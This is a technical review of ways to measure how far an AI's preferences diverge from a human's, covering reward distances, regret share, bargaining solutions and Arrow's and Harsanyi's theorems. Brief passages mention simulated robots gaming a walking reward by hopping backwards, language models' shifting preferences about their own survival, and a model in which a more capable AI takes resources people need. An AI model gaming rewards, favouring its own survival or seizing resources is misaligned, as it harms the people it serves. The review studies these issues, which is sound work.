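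| Reward function | Random | Expert | Mixture | True reward earned after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to labelled rewards | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons of paths | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Inferred from demonstrations (states only) | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Inferred from demonstrations (states and actions) | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
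| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

A policy trained on the true reward earned −5.2. For the four learned rewards, a small distance went with a good policy, even when the wall moved. Gleave and colleagues built the fifth reward, Mirage, to defeat the method. It matches the true reward everywhere except near a false goal, which it rewards more than the real one. Random agents rarely get there and experts almost never do, so under either of those distributions Mirage looks closer to the true reward than any learned reward does. Only the mixture distribution reveals the difference.

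### STARC and the loss from optimizing the wrong reward

EPIC's standard version doesn't use knowledge of how the environment works. When the environment is known, rewards can vary in a third way without changing how policies rank, because only an action's expected reward matters. If the robot's "stay" action always works, the reward for choosing "stay" in the hall and landing in the kitchen can be any number, since that never happens. If an action has several possible outcomes, reward can move between them as long as the expected reward stays the same. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) call this redistribution in *STARC*. In a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies alike if and only if they differ only by a positive multiple, potential shaping and redistribution.

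STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that ignore all three. The first step, *canonicalization*, removes shaping and redistribution. One way is to fix any policy, such as acting at random, and work out the expected total reward *V*(*s*) that it earns from each state. The canonical reward for taking action *a* in state *s* is then the expected value of

R(*s*, *a*, *S*′) − *V*(*s*) + *γV*(*S*′),

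where *S*′ is the state that the environment produces. In the two-room example, *V* is 1 in both rooms for the human, and 1 in the hall and 5 in the kitchen for the AI. Both parties again get 0.5 for steps into the kitchen and −0.5 for steps into the hall. The second step divides each canonical reward function by its own size, which removes the unit. The third measures the distance between the results. Any norm will do for the size, including the gap between the party's best and worst policies.

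What should such a distance guarantee? Write *J*_H(*π*) for the expected total reward of policy *π* by the human's reward function. A distance *d* is *sound* if there is a constant *U* such that, whenever the AI's reward function ranks *π*₂ at least as high as *π*₁,

*J*_H(*π*₁) − *J*_H(*π*₂) ≤ *U* × (max *J*_H − min *J*_H) × *d*.

The left side is what the human loses if the AI moves from *π*₁ to *π*₂, so with a sound distance a small *d* guarantees a small loss. A distance is *complete* if there is also a positive constant *L* such that, for any two reward functions, some pair of policies that the AI ranks this way costs the human at least *L* × (max *J*_H − min *J*_H) × *d*. A large *d* then means that a large loss is possible. (A further clause requires a distance of zero between two parties who are both indifferent among all policies.)

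Dividing both sides by max *J*_H − min *J*_H turns the loss into a share of the gap between the human's best and worst policies, so the bound still doesn't compare utilities between the human and the AI. If the human's rewards are multiplied by ten, the loss and the gap both grow tenfold and the share stays the same. The AI's rewards matter only through how they rank policies, which rescaling doesn't change.

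Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete, and that any two distances with both properties stay within constant multiples of each other. But the constants depend on the environment, so a distance of 0.1 doesn't mean that the human loses 10%.

They then prove that no EPIC-like metric is sound, where "EPIC-like" means that it removes shaping and scale but not redistribution. The proof takes two reward functions that disagree completely and adds a large reward to both for something irrelevant, which makes them look similar. Say that the human gets 1 for every step into the kitchen and the AI gets −1. Their EPIC distance is 1, the maximum. Now give both an extra 100 for choosing "stay" in the hall and landing in the kitchen, which is impossible. The AI's best policy is still to stay in the hall, which is the human's worst, so the human still loses the whole gap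 between their best and worst policies. But if every combination of start, action and destination has equal weight, the EPIC distance drops to 0.017. Leaving the impossible transitions out of the correlation only raises it to 0.03, because the averages in the first step still include them. A larger bonus brings the distance as close to zero as we like, so no constant *U* can work. The general proof uses the same construction in any environment, starting from a reward function and its negative.

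This is consistent with the earlier bound for EPIC, which multiplies the distance by the size of the human's rewards. That size includes the extra 100, so the bound holds but allows a very large loss. Both bounds still hold when the rewards are rescaled independently. Skalse and colleagues argue that the gap between the best and worst policies is the better standard because it measures how much the human could gain or lose in practice.

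EPIC isn't complete either. Suppose two reward functions give reward only for one action in one state, and give different positive amounts depending on where it leads. Both favour taking that action as often as possible in every environment, but the EPIC distance between them is above zero.

Skalse and colleagues tested how much this matters for ordinary rewards by comparing 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in small random environments. The correlation between distance and loss was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC distance with the same norms. The choice of norm could matter more than the choice of method. With poorly chosen norms, EPIC's first step gave a correlation of only 0.052. In a larger simulation of a robot arm, they had to estimate the STARC distance from samples. The estimate put a reward function 0.90 away from a shaped copy of itself, where the correct distance is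 zero, and 1.71 away from its exact opposite. Such estimates can rank reward functions but can't show that two are equivalent.

### When few transitions are observed

An analyst with only a log of behaviour will have seen few of the transitions that these formulas average over. A 10 × 10 grid has 100 states and at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) show in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that missing transitions distort EPIC. The usual way of estimating its averages divides by the full number of transitions, so a missing one counts as a reward of zero. In a test with eight states, they applied 1,000 random shapings to the same reward, which should all have given the same standard value. The values matched when every transition was observed, but had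 a standard deviation of 2.84 when about a third were missing and 7.36 when 77% were missing.

Their own distance, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), averages over states that follow one another in the data, and adds four more averages to cancel the remaining shaping. They prove that its worst-case error from leftover shaping is a third of EPIC's and half that of DARD, a 2022 variant that uses a model of the environment. The proof assumes that hardly any transitions are missing from the averages that follow the environment's dynamics. On 20 × 20 grids, the distance between a reward function and its shaped copy fell towards zero with much less data under SRRD. When the agent could only move to adjacent squares, EPIC did barely better than correlating the raw rewards.

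Nyanhongo and colleagues also used the distances to identify which agent had produced a given reward function, in seven settings that ranged from StarCraft II to hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases and than DARD in 24. Its average accuracy was about 74%, a modest gain over 70% for both EPIC and DARD and 67% for raw rewards. This shows that SRRD is better at telling agents apart, which is easier than predicting what someone would lose. They did not test STARC, arguing that computing *V* takes nearly as much work as the policy training that such distances are meant to avoid.

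### Later tests on learned rewards

Researchers now commonly use EPIC to evaluate learned rewards. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning vision-language models brought their rewards closer to the true ones in every environment tested. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses EPIC to evaluate rewards inferred from demonstrations. A robot arm can reach the same point in different postures. The true reward depended only on the fingertip, but rewards learned from demonstrations in one posture penalized the others, so their EPIC distances from the true reward were high. Anyone who infers a person's rewards from their behaviour could likewise mistake a habit for a preference.

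*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports experiments in which language models wrote reward functions for simulated robots, received the trained robots' results, and revised the code. The rewards were much closer to the benchmark's own reward than random ones were. On one set of tasks, their distance from it was about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But revision didn't generally bring them closer, and distance was almost unrelated to the robots' scores, with rank correlations of −0.08 and +0.08 on two sets of tasks.

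EPIC's theory allows for this, since a large distance doesn't imply a large loss. The bound also applies to the best possible policies, whereas these robots trained for a limited time. How quickly a robot learns depends partly on shaping, which EPIC is designed to remove. The transitions also came from competent policies, so their coverage was narrow in the same way as the coverage that hid Mirage.

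### Applying the distances to a human and an AI

None of these distances requires an interpersonal comparison, because each party's rewards are divided by their own size. For a known environment, a small STARC distance gives a stronger guarantee than a correlation over a list of options, because it limits the human's loss under every policy the AI might adopt.

STARC needs either a model of the environment or the ability to sample from it, and its guarantee holds only in that environment. EPIC doesn't need the model, but without it the bound can be too loose to be useful. Some of these limits are unavoidable. In an environment where actions have no effect, all policies are equally good, so nobody loses anything however different the rewards are. Gleave and colleagues conclude that no distance can put a lower limit on the loss in arbitrary environments. Both methods also use the same discount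 factor for both parties. A party with a discount factor of 0.9 would value the 4 it gets back on leaving the kitchen at 3.6, so it would gain from a deposit of 2.

The greater difficulty is obtaining the human's reward function. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends these distances for datasets that contain the true rewards, but no such dataset exists for what a person wants overall. Even rewards that experts write for a single task can be wrong. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that simulated humanoids could earn most of a benchmark's reward for walking by hopping backwards. A small distance from that benchmark's reward function would therefore not show agreement with what its designers wanted.

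A similar problem arises for the AI, because the reward used in training may not describe what the trained system does. In the maze experiment, the two rewards inferred from demonstrations were far from the true reward, and new policies trained on them failed. But the policies trained alongside those rewards earned −5.4 and −5.1, about as much as a policy trained on the true reward. For an AI that already exists, an analyst would have to estimate rewards from its choices, as for the human.

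Muslimani and colleagues avoid the need for a human reward function by asking people to rank paths, or lotteries over paths. Their *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

(*P* − *Q*) / √((*P* + *Q* + *X*)(*P* + *Q* + *Y*)),

where *P* and *Q* are the numbers of pairs on which the person and the reward function agree and disagree, and *X* and *Y* are the numbers of pairs tied only for the reward function and only for the person. In their driving example, a safe trip earns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash is then worth 4, which is better than staying parked. Someone who would rather stay parked, but otherwise agrees, gives this reward function a coefficient of 0.67.

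In one study, 11 practitioners picked reward functions that trained good policies 41% more often when they had access to the coefficient. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses it to judge learned rewards in environments where training even one policy is expensive. Rescaling the reward functions independently doesn't change the coefficient, and neither does shaping if all the paths start from the same distribution of states. But the coefficient covers only the comparisons that someone has made, so a high value doesn't limit what the person could lose on paths outside those comparisons.

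## Measuring what the human loses when the AI chooses

Someone who lets an AI choose for them may care more about how much worse off its choices leave them than about how similar its preferences are to theirs. An analyst can measure that loss on the person's own utility scale, and needs the AI's utilities only to predict what it will choose.

### Regret share

A party's *regret share* for an option *x* is what it loses by getting *x* instead of its best option, divided by the gap between its best and worst options:

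(max *u* − *u*(*x*)) / (max *u* − min *u*).

This measure is 0 for the party's best option and 1 for its worst. Like the loss in the STARC bound, it is a ratio of two differences in one party's utility, so rescaling that utility doesn't change it.

In the running example, the human's utilities for a, b, c and d are 10, 6, 2 and 0, and the AI's are 4, 10, 6 and 0. If the AI chooses, it picks b and the human loses 4 out of 10, a regret share of 0.4. If the human chooses, they pick a and the AI's regret share is 0.6. Regret share therefore depends on who chooses, unlike a correlation, which is symmetric. As before, the two figures show who loses more only if both ranges matter equally.

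Like the range-based score, regret share doesn't change when copies of d are added, but it depends heavily on the best and worst options. Without d, the human's range shrinks to 8 and their loss from b rises to 0.5. The AI's loss from a rises to 1, because a is now its worst option. Adding a catastrophe with a utility of −90 for both the human and the AI would cut the human's loss to 0.04.

Another possible reference point is a random choice. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) divides the loss by the gap between the best policy and a random one. In the example, a random choice gives the human 4.5 on average, so choosing b gives a normalized loss of 4/5.5, or 0.73. Choosing c gives 1.45, and anything above 1 is worse than choosing at random. This version is less sensitive to one extreme option, but duplicating options again changes the result. With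 three copies of d, the normalized loss from b falls to 0.57.

A small loss on one menu is weak evidence about the AI's preferences. Suppose another AI has utilities of 10, 0, 8 and 9 for a, b, c and d. It picks a, so the human loses nothing, even though its utilities have a correlation of −0.09 with the human's. If a becomes unavailable, this AI picks d, the human's worst option.

An analyst can look for this by averaging over many menus, but has to decide what to divide each loss by. On a menu of two options, the regret share is always 0 or 1, so its average over all pairs is just the share of pairs on which the parties disagree, which is 2 out of 6 for the original AI. Dividing by the human's range over the full list instead preserves the relative sizes of the losses. The human then loses 0.4 when the original AI picks b over a and 0.8 when it picks c over a, for an average of 0.2 over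 the six pairs.

Some losses can't be traced to a single decision. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, consider people who want a decision rule to avoid harming protected groups disproportionately. Whether a particular decision goes against that wish depends on what the rule does in other cases, so adding up losses case by case can miss this kind of loss. Measuring what these people lose therefore requires comparing whole decision rules.

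### Kosoy's measure for games

In a game, the human's result depends on their own actions as well as the AI's. Turner (2021), in *Question about defining alignment in simple setting*, asked for a number measuring how aligned one player is with another. Turner wanted this number to stay the same under separate positive affine rescalings of each player's payoffs. The number could differ between the two players, since one player in a Prisoner's Dilemma might always cooperate while the other always defects.

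Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, proposed a measure that Turner considers a solution. Hold the human's strategy fixed and work out the human's expected utility under the AI's actual strategy, under the AI strategy that would be worst for the human, and under the one that would be best. The AI's alignment with the human is

(actual − worst) / (best − worst).

This score is one minus the human's regret share, where the options are the AI's possible strategies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the player who cooperates scores 1 and the player who defects scores 0.

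The AI's utilities don't appear in the formula, but an analyst can use them to predict its strategy, for example by assuming that it does whatever is best for itself given what the human does. That prediction depends only on the AI's preferences, so rescaling either party's utilities independently still doesn't change the score. Under this assumption, an AI scores 1 in a common-payoff game and 0 in a constant-sum game, as Turner wanted, provided that its choice affects how well the human does.

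Sometimes the AI's choice makes no difference to the human's expected payoff, and the formula gives 0/0. This happens in the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, because both players choose at random. To avoid this, Kosoy suggests letting the AI choose after seeing the human's strategy.

The score can change completely when the human acts differently. In the earlier game with a correlation of −0.98, the human picks a row and the AI picks a column. If the human picks the top row, they get 1 from the left column and 2 from the right. The AI prefers the right, so it scores 1. If the human picks the bottom row, they get −10 from the left and 1 from the right. The AI prefers the left in this row, so it scores 0, although its preferences over the four outcomes haven't changed.

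Kosoy's measure scores an action, whereas "aligned" usually describes the party that acts. A hostile AI scores 1 if it accidentally brings about the human's best outcome, and a well-meaning AI may score 0 if it misjudges the situation. If an analyst instead scored everything the AI ever does as one long strategy, a high score would mean that the AI serves the human well overall. But calculating that score would require knowing how the AI behaves in every situation, which is what people want an alignment score to help them predict.

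### Separating preference from capability

Sourbut and colleagues avoid this problem by pairing their individual alignment score with an *individual capability* score, the share of its attainable utility that an agent gets, given what the others do. This score has the same form as Kosoy's measure but uses the agent's own utilities. It also stays the same when each agent's utilities are rescaled independently. Sourbut and colleagues prove that any value of one score can occur with any value of the other.

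The AI in the running example has an alignment score of 0.45 whatever it picks. Its capability and the human's loss depend on the choice:

| AI picks | AI's capability | Human's regret share |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0.4 |
| c | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| d | 0 | 1 |

The human does best when the AI makes a particular mistake, so a more capable AI isn't always better for a person whose preferences it doesn't share.

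The AI's capability and the closeness of its preferences to the human's together limit the human's loss. Let *D* be the largest difference between the human's and the AI's range-normalized utilities for any option. An AI with capability *k* picks an option with utility *k* on its own normalized scale, and therefore at least *k* − *D* on the human's. The human's regret share is then at most (1 − *k*) + *D*. Here *D* is 0.6, so the human's regret share with a fully capable AI is at most 0.6, and it is actually 0.4. Sourbut and colleagues prove more general bounds for several people who each have an AI agent.

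Capability is harder to estimate than alignment. In simulations, Sourbut and colleagues could estimate alignment from a sample of outcomes and both parties' payoffs. To estimate capability, an analyst must also know what else the agent could have achieved, which may never become apparent if the agent always performs at the same level.

### Axelrod's index of conflict

In 1967, the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed an index of conflict of interest that gives one figure for both parties. It starts from a *no-agreement point*, the pair of utilities that the parties get if they fail to agree. Each party can demand anything between its no-agreement utility and the most it could get. On a graph with one party's utility on each axis, the possible pairs of demands fill a rectangle. Axelrod's index is the share of the rectangle where no available outcome satisfies both demands.

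*Stubbornness, Power, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Multiple Equilibria* (Hausken, 2007) works through a case with two possible agreements, worth (4, 3) and (3, 4) to the two players. Without an agreement they get (1, 2). The first player could get at most 6 and the second at most 5, but only if the other gets no more than their no-agreement payoff. The rectangle of demands is therefore 5 wide and 3 high, with an area of 15. The agreement (4, 3) satisfies the demands in an area of 3 × 1 = 3, and (3, 4) satisfies those in an area of 2 × 2 = 4. These areas overlap by 2, so together they cover 5. The demands in the remaining area of 10 cannot be satisfied, so the index is 10/15, or 2/3.

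If the first player's utilities double, every width on the graph doubles, so the areas become 20 and 30 and the index is still 2/3. Adding a constant to a player's utilities shifts the whole graph, including the no-agreement point, without changing any area. Rescaling each player's utilities independently therefore doesn't change the index.

The index does depend on the most each player could get. If neither could get more than 4, the rectangle would have an area of 6, of which only 1 is unattainable, and the index would be 1/6. The index also depends on the no-agreement point, even when the parties' preferences stay the same. In the running example, if failing to agree leads to d, the index over the four sure options is 0.24. If it leads to c, the AI would never accept a, and b is the best remaining option for both, so the index is 0.

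Malouf and Roth (1981), in *Disagreement in Bargaining*, ran an experiment to test what the index predicts. The index was a good predictor of how long people took to reach an agreement in a given game, but not of how often they failed to reach one.

Hausken defines conflict by how often people fail to agree, and objects to how Axelrod's index treats what a player loses by holding out. When (4, 3) and (3, 4) are the only possible agreements, raising the second player's no-agreement payoff from 2 to 3 doubles the index to 1/3. The second player then loses nothing by refusing (4, 3). Hausken argues that the first player should foresee this refusal and give in, so there should be no fight. If the no-agreement payoff falls instead, the second player has more reason to accept (4, 3), which encourages the first player to insist on it.

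Hausken's alternative measures each player's incentive to be stubborn. The first player's incentive is their gain from getting their preferred agreement instead of the other one, multiplied by the second player's loss from refusing that preferred agreement. The second player's incentive has the same form. Dividing each incentive by their sum gives two shares, and the conflict measure is four times the product of the shares. Each incentive is the product of one utility difference from each player's scale, so rescaling cancels here too.

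| No-agreement point | Axelrod's index | Hausken's measure |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/9 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 1/6 | 8/9 |
| (1, 3) | 1/3 | 0 |

Neither measure changes when the players' utilities are rescaled independently, but the two measures rank these three cases in opposite orders. Malouf and Roth's result suggests that Axelrod's index is a poor guide to how often bargaining breaks down, but it doesn't show that Hausken's measure is better. Hausken's measure also doesn't depend on the stakes, so two equally stubborn players get the maximum score whether they disagree about a penny or a trillion dollars.

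### The Nash product

Adding up the two parties' utilities requires a common unit, but multiplying their gains over a no-agreement point does not. The *Nash product* for an option *x* is

(*u*_H(*x*) − *u*_H(no agreement)) × (*u*_A(*x*) − *u*_A(no agreement)).

The subtractions remove any constant added to either party's utilities. Multiplying the AI's utilities by 10 multiplies every option's product by 10, which leaves the order of the options unchanged. If the no-agreement outcome is d, the products are 40 for a, 60 for b and 12 for c, so b comes first on every scale. The size of each product still depends on the units, but the ratio between two products doesn't, so the product for a is always two thirds of the product for b.

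John Nash proved in 1950 that only one rule meets four conditions, which *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries* (de Clippel, 2009) restates. The rule must leave no way to make one party better off without making the other worse off. It must treat the parties alike when their positions are symmetric, and its result must stay the same when their utilities are rescaled or when options it didn't select are removed. This rule picks the outcome, or the lottery over outcomes, with the highest product. In the example, it picks a lottery with a 1/12 chance of a and an 11/12 chance of b. De Clippel stresses that the solution depends only on the parties' preferences over lotteries.

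The solution still implies a rate of exchange between the two scales. Shapley looked for outcomes that are both efficient and equitable once each party's utilities are multiplied by a suitable factor. The lottery gives the human an expected gain of 6.33 and the AI 9.5, so multiplying the human's gain by 1.5 makes the two equal. With the same factor, the two parties' gains add up to 19 under both a and b, the highest total available. The bargaining rule and the available options determine this rate, so it isn't evidence about whose gains are larger.

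Suppose the only outcomes are one that the human wants, one that the AI wants and no agreement, and that a party gains nothing unless it gets the outcome it wants. Maximizing the Nash product then gives each party an even chance of getting its outcome, even if one badly needs it and the other barely cares. Either party would simply prefer a higher chance to a lower one, so its choices between lotteries don't show how much it cares.

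Other rules also work without a common unit of utility. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both parties the same share of the largest gain each could get. In the example, it picks a lottery with a 40% chance of a and a 60% chance of b, which gives both parties a regret share of 0.24. Under the Nash product, the human's regret share is 0.37 and the AI's is 0.05. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a similar example about dividing a pie, and calls choosing between these rules "a choice of axiom rather than of optimiser".

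### What happens if a human and an AI fail to agree

According to the same paper, designers of systems with several agents must specify what each agent gets if cooperation fails, but they usually leave it implicit. If two people haggling over a car can't agree, it is fairly clear that the seller keeps the car and the buyer keeps the money. If a human and an AI can't agree, the human might do the task alone, use a different AI or switch this one off. If doing the task alone leads to a, the human will accept nothing else, so the agreed outcome is a. If it leads to d, maximizing the Nash product gives b eleven times out of twelve.

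Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, distinguishes two easily confused reference points. One is how well each party would do if the other didn't exist. The other is how well each would do if bargaining failed, which depends on what the parties can do to each other. Bargaining guarantees a party only the second. Suppose the human could get a, worth 10 to them, before the AI existed, but refusing the AI's terms now leads to d. The Nash solution gives the human an expected utility of 6.33, which is well above their utility from d but well below the 10 they could get before.

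In Mohseni's model, the human's position if bargaining fails gets worse as the AI becomes better able to take land, energy or materials that people need. A score based on the no-agreement point therefore depends on power as well as preferences, and it could change when the AI becomes stronger even if neither party's preferences change. The AI's utility at that point is also hard to measure, because it may require a utility for being switched off, and Trhlik and colleagues found that language models' rankings of outcomes about their own survival shifted between writing tasks.

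Mohseni also describes the AI's alignment by a weight *α*. The AI maximizes (1 − *α*) times its own goal output plus *α* times the human's payoff. Mohseni points out that a value such as 0.9 makes sense only relative to a choice of units. If the goal output is measured in units a tenth of the size, its numbers become ten times as large, and the weight must rise from 0.9 to about 0.99 to describe the same preferences.

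### When a misaligned assistant helps

Often an AI only draws up a shortlist and the human makes the final choice. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, prove that a person can then gain more from an algorithm whose ranking differs from the person's own than from one whose ranking matches it. In their model, the algorithm shows the options it ranks highest, and the person picks from these but sometimes misjudges which they prefer.

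In one example, Alice prefers route 1 to route 2 and route 2 to route 3, but mistakes route 2 for the best one 10% of the time. A map service shows her only routes 1 and 3. She never confuses those two, so she always picks the best route. A service that ranked the routes as she does would have shown her routes 1 and 2, leaving her with a 10% chance of a mistake.

The theorem compares two algorithms that differ only in the order of two options. The first ranks them as the person does, and the second swaps them. The second algorithm shows the better of the two less often, so the person picks that option less often and picks every other option at least as often. The person gains from the swap if the two options are the least valuable ones, but loses if the better one is their favourite.

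When only the favourite has any value, the best algorithm ranks it first and the others in the reverse of the person's order. The worst algorithm ranks the favourite last and the others in the person's order. With ten options, Kendall's tau between the person's ranking and the algorithm's is −0.6 for the best algorithm and +0.6 for the worst.

Part of this contrast comes from counting pairs in which both options are worthless to the person, as nine of the ten options are. If we count only the nine pairs that include the favourite, the best algorithm agrees with the person on all nine and the worst on none. But an algorithm with the person's own ranking also agrees on all nine, and it still serves them less well than the best one. Song and colleagues also give an example in which the swapped options differ in value. The person values four options at 100, 2, 1 and 1, and gains when the algorithm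 swaps the second and third.

The benefit disappears if the person's choices are very noisy or the swapped options are nearly as good as the best. The earlier person, whose choices followed a Luce model with strengths of 1, 2/3 and 1/3 for x, y and z, picks x 60% of the time from x and y, and 75% of the time from x and z. If only x is worth having, the shortlist of x and z is better. But if their utilities are the logarithms of the strengths, shifted so that z is at 0, their expected utility is 0.94 from x and y and only 0.82 from x and z, because y is still worth 0.69 to them when they don't pick x.

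Whether the person gains doesn't depend on the scale of their utilities, but one of Song and colleagues' tests for detecting a gain does. The test requires the value of a much better option to be a large enough multiple of the value of the better option in the swapped pair. In the example with four options, the ratio is 100/2 = 50, which passes. Adding 100 to every value changes no preference, but it lowers the ratio to about 2, so the test no longer detects the gain.

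A high agreement score therefore doesn't show how much an assistant helps. To measure that, Song and colleagues compare what a person gets with the algorithm to what they would get alone, and say the algorithm achieves *uplift* if everyone who uses it does better with it. Each person's outcomes are compared on their own scale, so uplift needs no common unit. But the result applies only when the person makes the final choice. An algorithm that ranks the person's favourite first and everything else in the reverse of their order may produce excellent shortlists. If it made the choice itself and the favourite were unavailable, it would pick the option the person ranks last.

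## From one human to many: what the impossibility theorems rule out

Most AI systems serve many people, so a developer will want to know how well a system agrees with all of them. Suppose a formula takes everyone's preferences and scores each AI policy by its agreement with the population. These scores rank the policies from best to worst, possibly with ties. Each person also ranks the policies, according to what the AI would do under each one. The formula therefore combines many people's rankings into one, so theorems about group rankings apply to it even if it wasn't designed as a voting rule.

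Take three people and the same four ways of handling a request. Person 1 is the human from the running example.

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| b | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| c | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four AIs each always take one of these options. By majority vote, a beats b because persons 1 and 3 prefer it, b beats c because persons 1 and 2 do, and c beats a because persons 2 and 3 do. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. No score can match these results, since a would have to score higher than b, b higher than c, and c higher than a. The utilities of a, b and c each add up to 18, but doubling person 1's utilities puts a first, doubling person 2's puts b first, and doubling person 3's puts c first.

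### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. Arrow's theorem concerns five conditions, which appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) in their now standard form. For a formula that ranks AI policies, they are:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the formula works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a complete ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
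- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers one policy to another, so does the group.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no person whose strict preferences the group always follows, whatever the others want.
- *Arrow's independence condition*: the group's ranking of two policies depends only on how people rank those two.

If there are at least three policies and a finite number of people, no formula meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails the social ordering condition. The independence condition is about changes in what people want, not about adding or removing options. If some people change their minds about c but nobody's preference between a and b changes, the group's ranking of a and b must stay the same.

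The proof is short for two people and three policies x, y and z. Suppose the first person prefers x to y, the second prefers y to x, and the group ranks x above y. By independence, it does so whenever they disagree in this way. Now let the first person rank the policies x, y, z and the second rank them y, z, x. The group ranks x above y, as before, and y above z, because both people do. It must then rank x above z, although the second person prefers z to x. By independence again, it does so whenever they disagree in this way about x and z. Similar steps show that the group follows the first person's preference on every pair, even when the second person is indifferent, so the first person is a dictator.

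If the group had put y higher, the second person would have become the dictator in the same way. A tie between x and y also makes the first person the dictator. If x is tied with y, and y is above z, then x is above z. The first person therefore wins the disagreement over x and z, and so wins every disagreement, including the one over x and y that was assumed to be a tie. In larger populations, a similar argument shrinks the set of people who always prevail until one person is left.

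None of this limits the score for one human and one AI. With a single person, a formula that ranks policies exactly as that person does meets every condition except non-dictatorship, and following that person is the purpose of the score. The AI's preferences don't count as a second vote, because the score measures how close they are to the human's and doesn't combine the two into a joint ranking. For a joint ranking, the human and the AI would be a group of two, and the theorem would apply. The Nash product avoids the impossibility by violating the independence condition, since its ranking of a against b depends on each party's utility for the no-agreement outcome.

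### Utilities in place of rankings

Arrow's formulas receive only rankings. Utilities also show the relative sizes of the gaps between a person's options, but Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that using them doesn't avoid Arrow's impossibility result if each person's utilities can be rescaled independently. Sen's independence condition looks less strict than Arrow's because it lets the group's ranking of x and y depend on everyone's utilities for x and y, not just on how they rank them.

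The extra generosity disappears because, as shown earlier, rescaling can turn a person's utilities for two options into any other two numbers in the same order. Let *u* and *v* be two possible lists of everyone's utilities, and suppose that each person ranks x and y the same way in both. Rescale each person's utilities in *u* so that their numbers for x and y match those in *v*. (For someone who is indifferent, adding a constant is enough.) Call the result *u*′. Then:

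1. *u* and *u*′ represent the same preferences, so the group's ranking is the same for both.
2. *u*′ and *v* contain the same numbers for x and y, so by independence the group ranks x and y the same way for both.

The group therefore ranks x and y the same way for *u* and *v*. Only people's rankings of the two options can affect the group's ranking of them. This is Arrow's original condition, so his impossibility theorem applies. Baccelli quotes Sen's comment that "cardinality alone seems to kill no dragons". Roberts (2006) explains in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that comparing the gaps between one person's utilities takes at least three options, and independence excludes the third.

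In *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, Morreau and Weymark (2016) object that Sen's framework doesn't distinguish a real change in well-being from a change in the scale used to measure it. This is a serious problem for measuring well-being, since a person whose numbers all double may really have twice as much at stake. It matters much less for utilities recovered from choices between lotteries, because those choices can't reveal such a change.

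Two options are too few to show the size of a gap, so we might weaken the independence condition and let the group consider three or more at a time. It could then take into account that b is almost as good as a for one person and far worse for another. The economist Paul Samuelson conjectured that an impossibility would remain even when individuals and society all express their preferences as von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, proved this for procedures that also meet a continuity axiom, and showed that it is false without that axiom. Continuity roughly means that a tiny change in people's utilities can't make the group's preferences jump. Some discontinuous procedures therefore remain possible, but a score that jumps in this way would be a poor choice for utilities fitted to noisy answers.

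### Harsanyi's weighted sum

John Harsanyi proved a more encouraging theorem in 1955. It leaves aside what happens when people change their minds, and considers only the preferences they actually have. Suppose that each person's preferences over lotteries meet the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, that the group's do too, and that the group respects unanimous preference and unanimous indifference. Then the group's utility is a weighted sum of people's utilities:

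*W*(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*) + constant.

If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, the group must be indifferent too, so the group's expected utility depends only on the list of people's expected utilities. When we mix two lotteries, each person's expected utility is the weighted average of its values for the two parts, and so is the group's. The group's expected utility must therefore be a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, plus a constant. Because the group follows unanimous preferences, we can choose weights that are never negative, with at least one above zero. To guarantee that every weight can be positive, the group must also prefer one lottery to another whenever some people prefer it and everyone else is indifferent.

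The theorem doesn't identify the weights, as Peitler and Schlag (2024) note in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*. One reason is that a weight, like the one in Mohseni's model, has no meaning without a unit, so "give everyone a weight of 1" is ambiguous until someone chooses the units. The other is that every set of positive weights respects unanimity. In the table, weights of 2, 1 and 1 put a first, weights of 1, 2 and 1 put b first, and weights of 1, 1 and 2 put c first. All of them put d last, which is the only thing the three people agree on.

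Sen's result explains why every formula for the weights violates at least one of the theorem's conditions. If the weights are fixed, rescaling one person's utilities can change the ranking. Weights that adjust to each person's scale, as in range normalization, prevent this, but they make the ranking of a and b depend on people's utilities for other options, which violates independence. Giving one person all the weight avoids both problems but makes that person a dictator.

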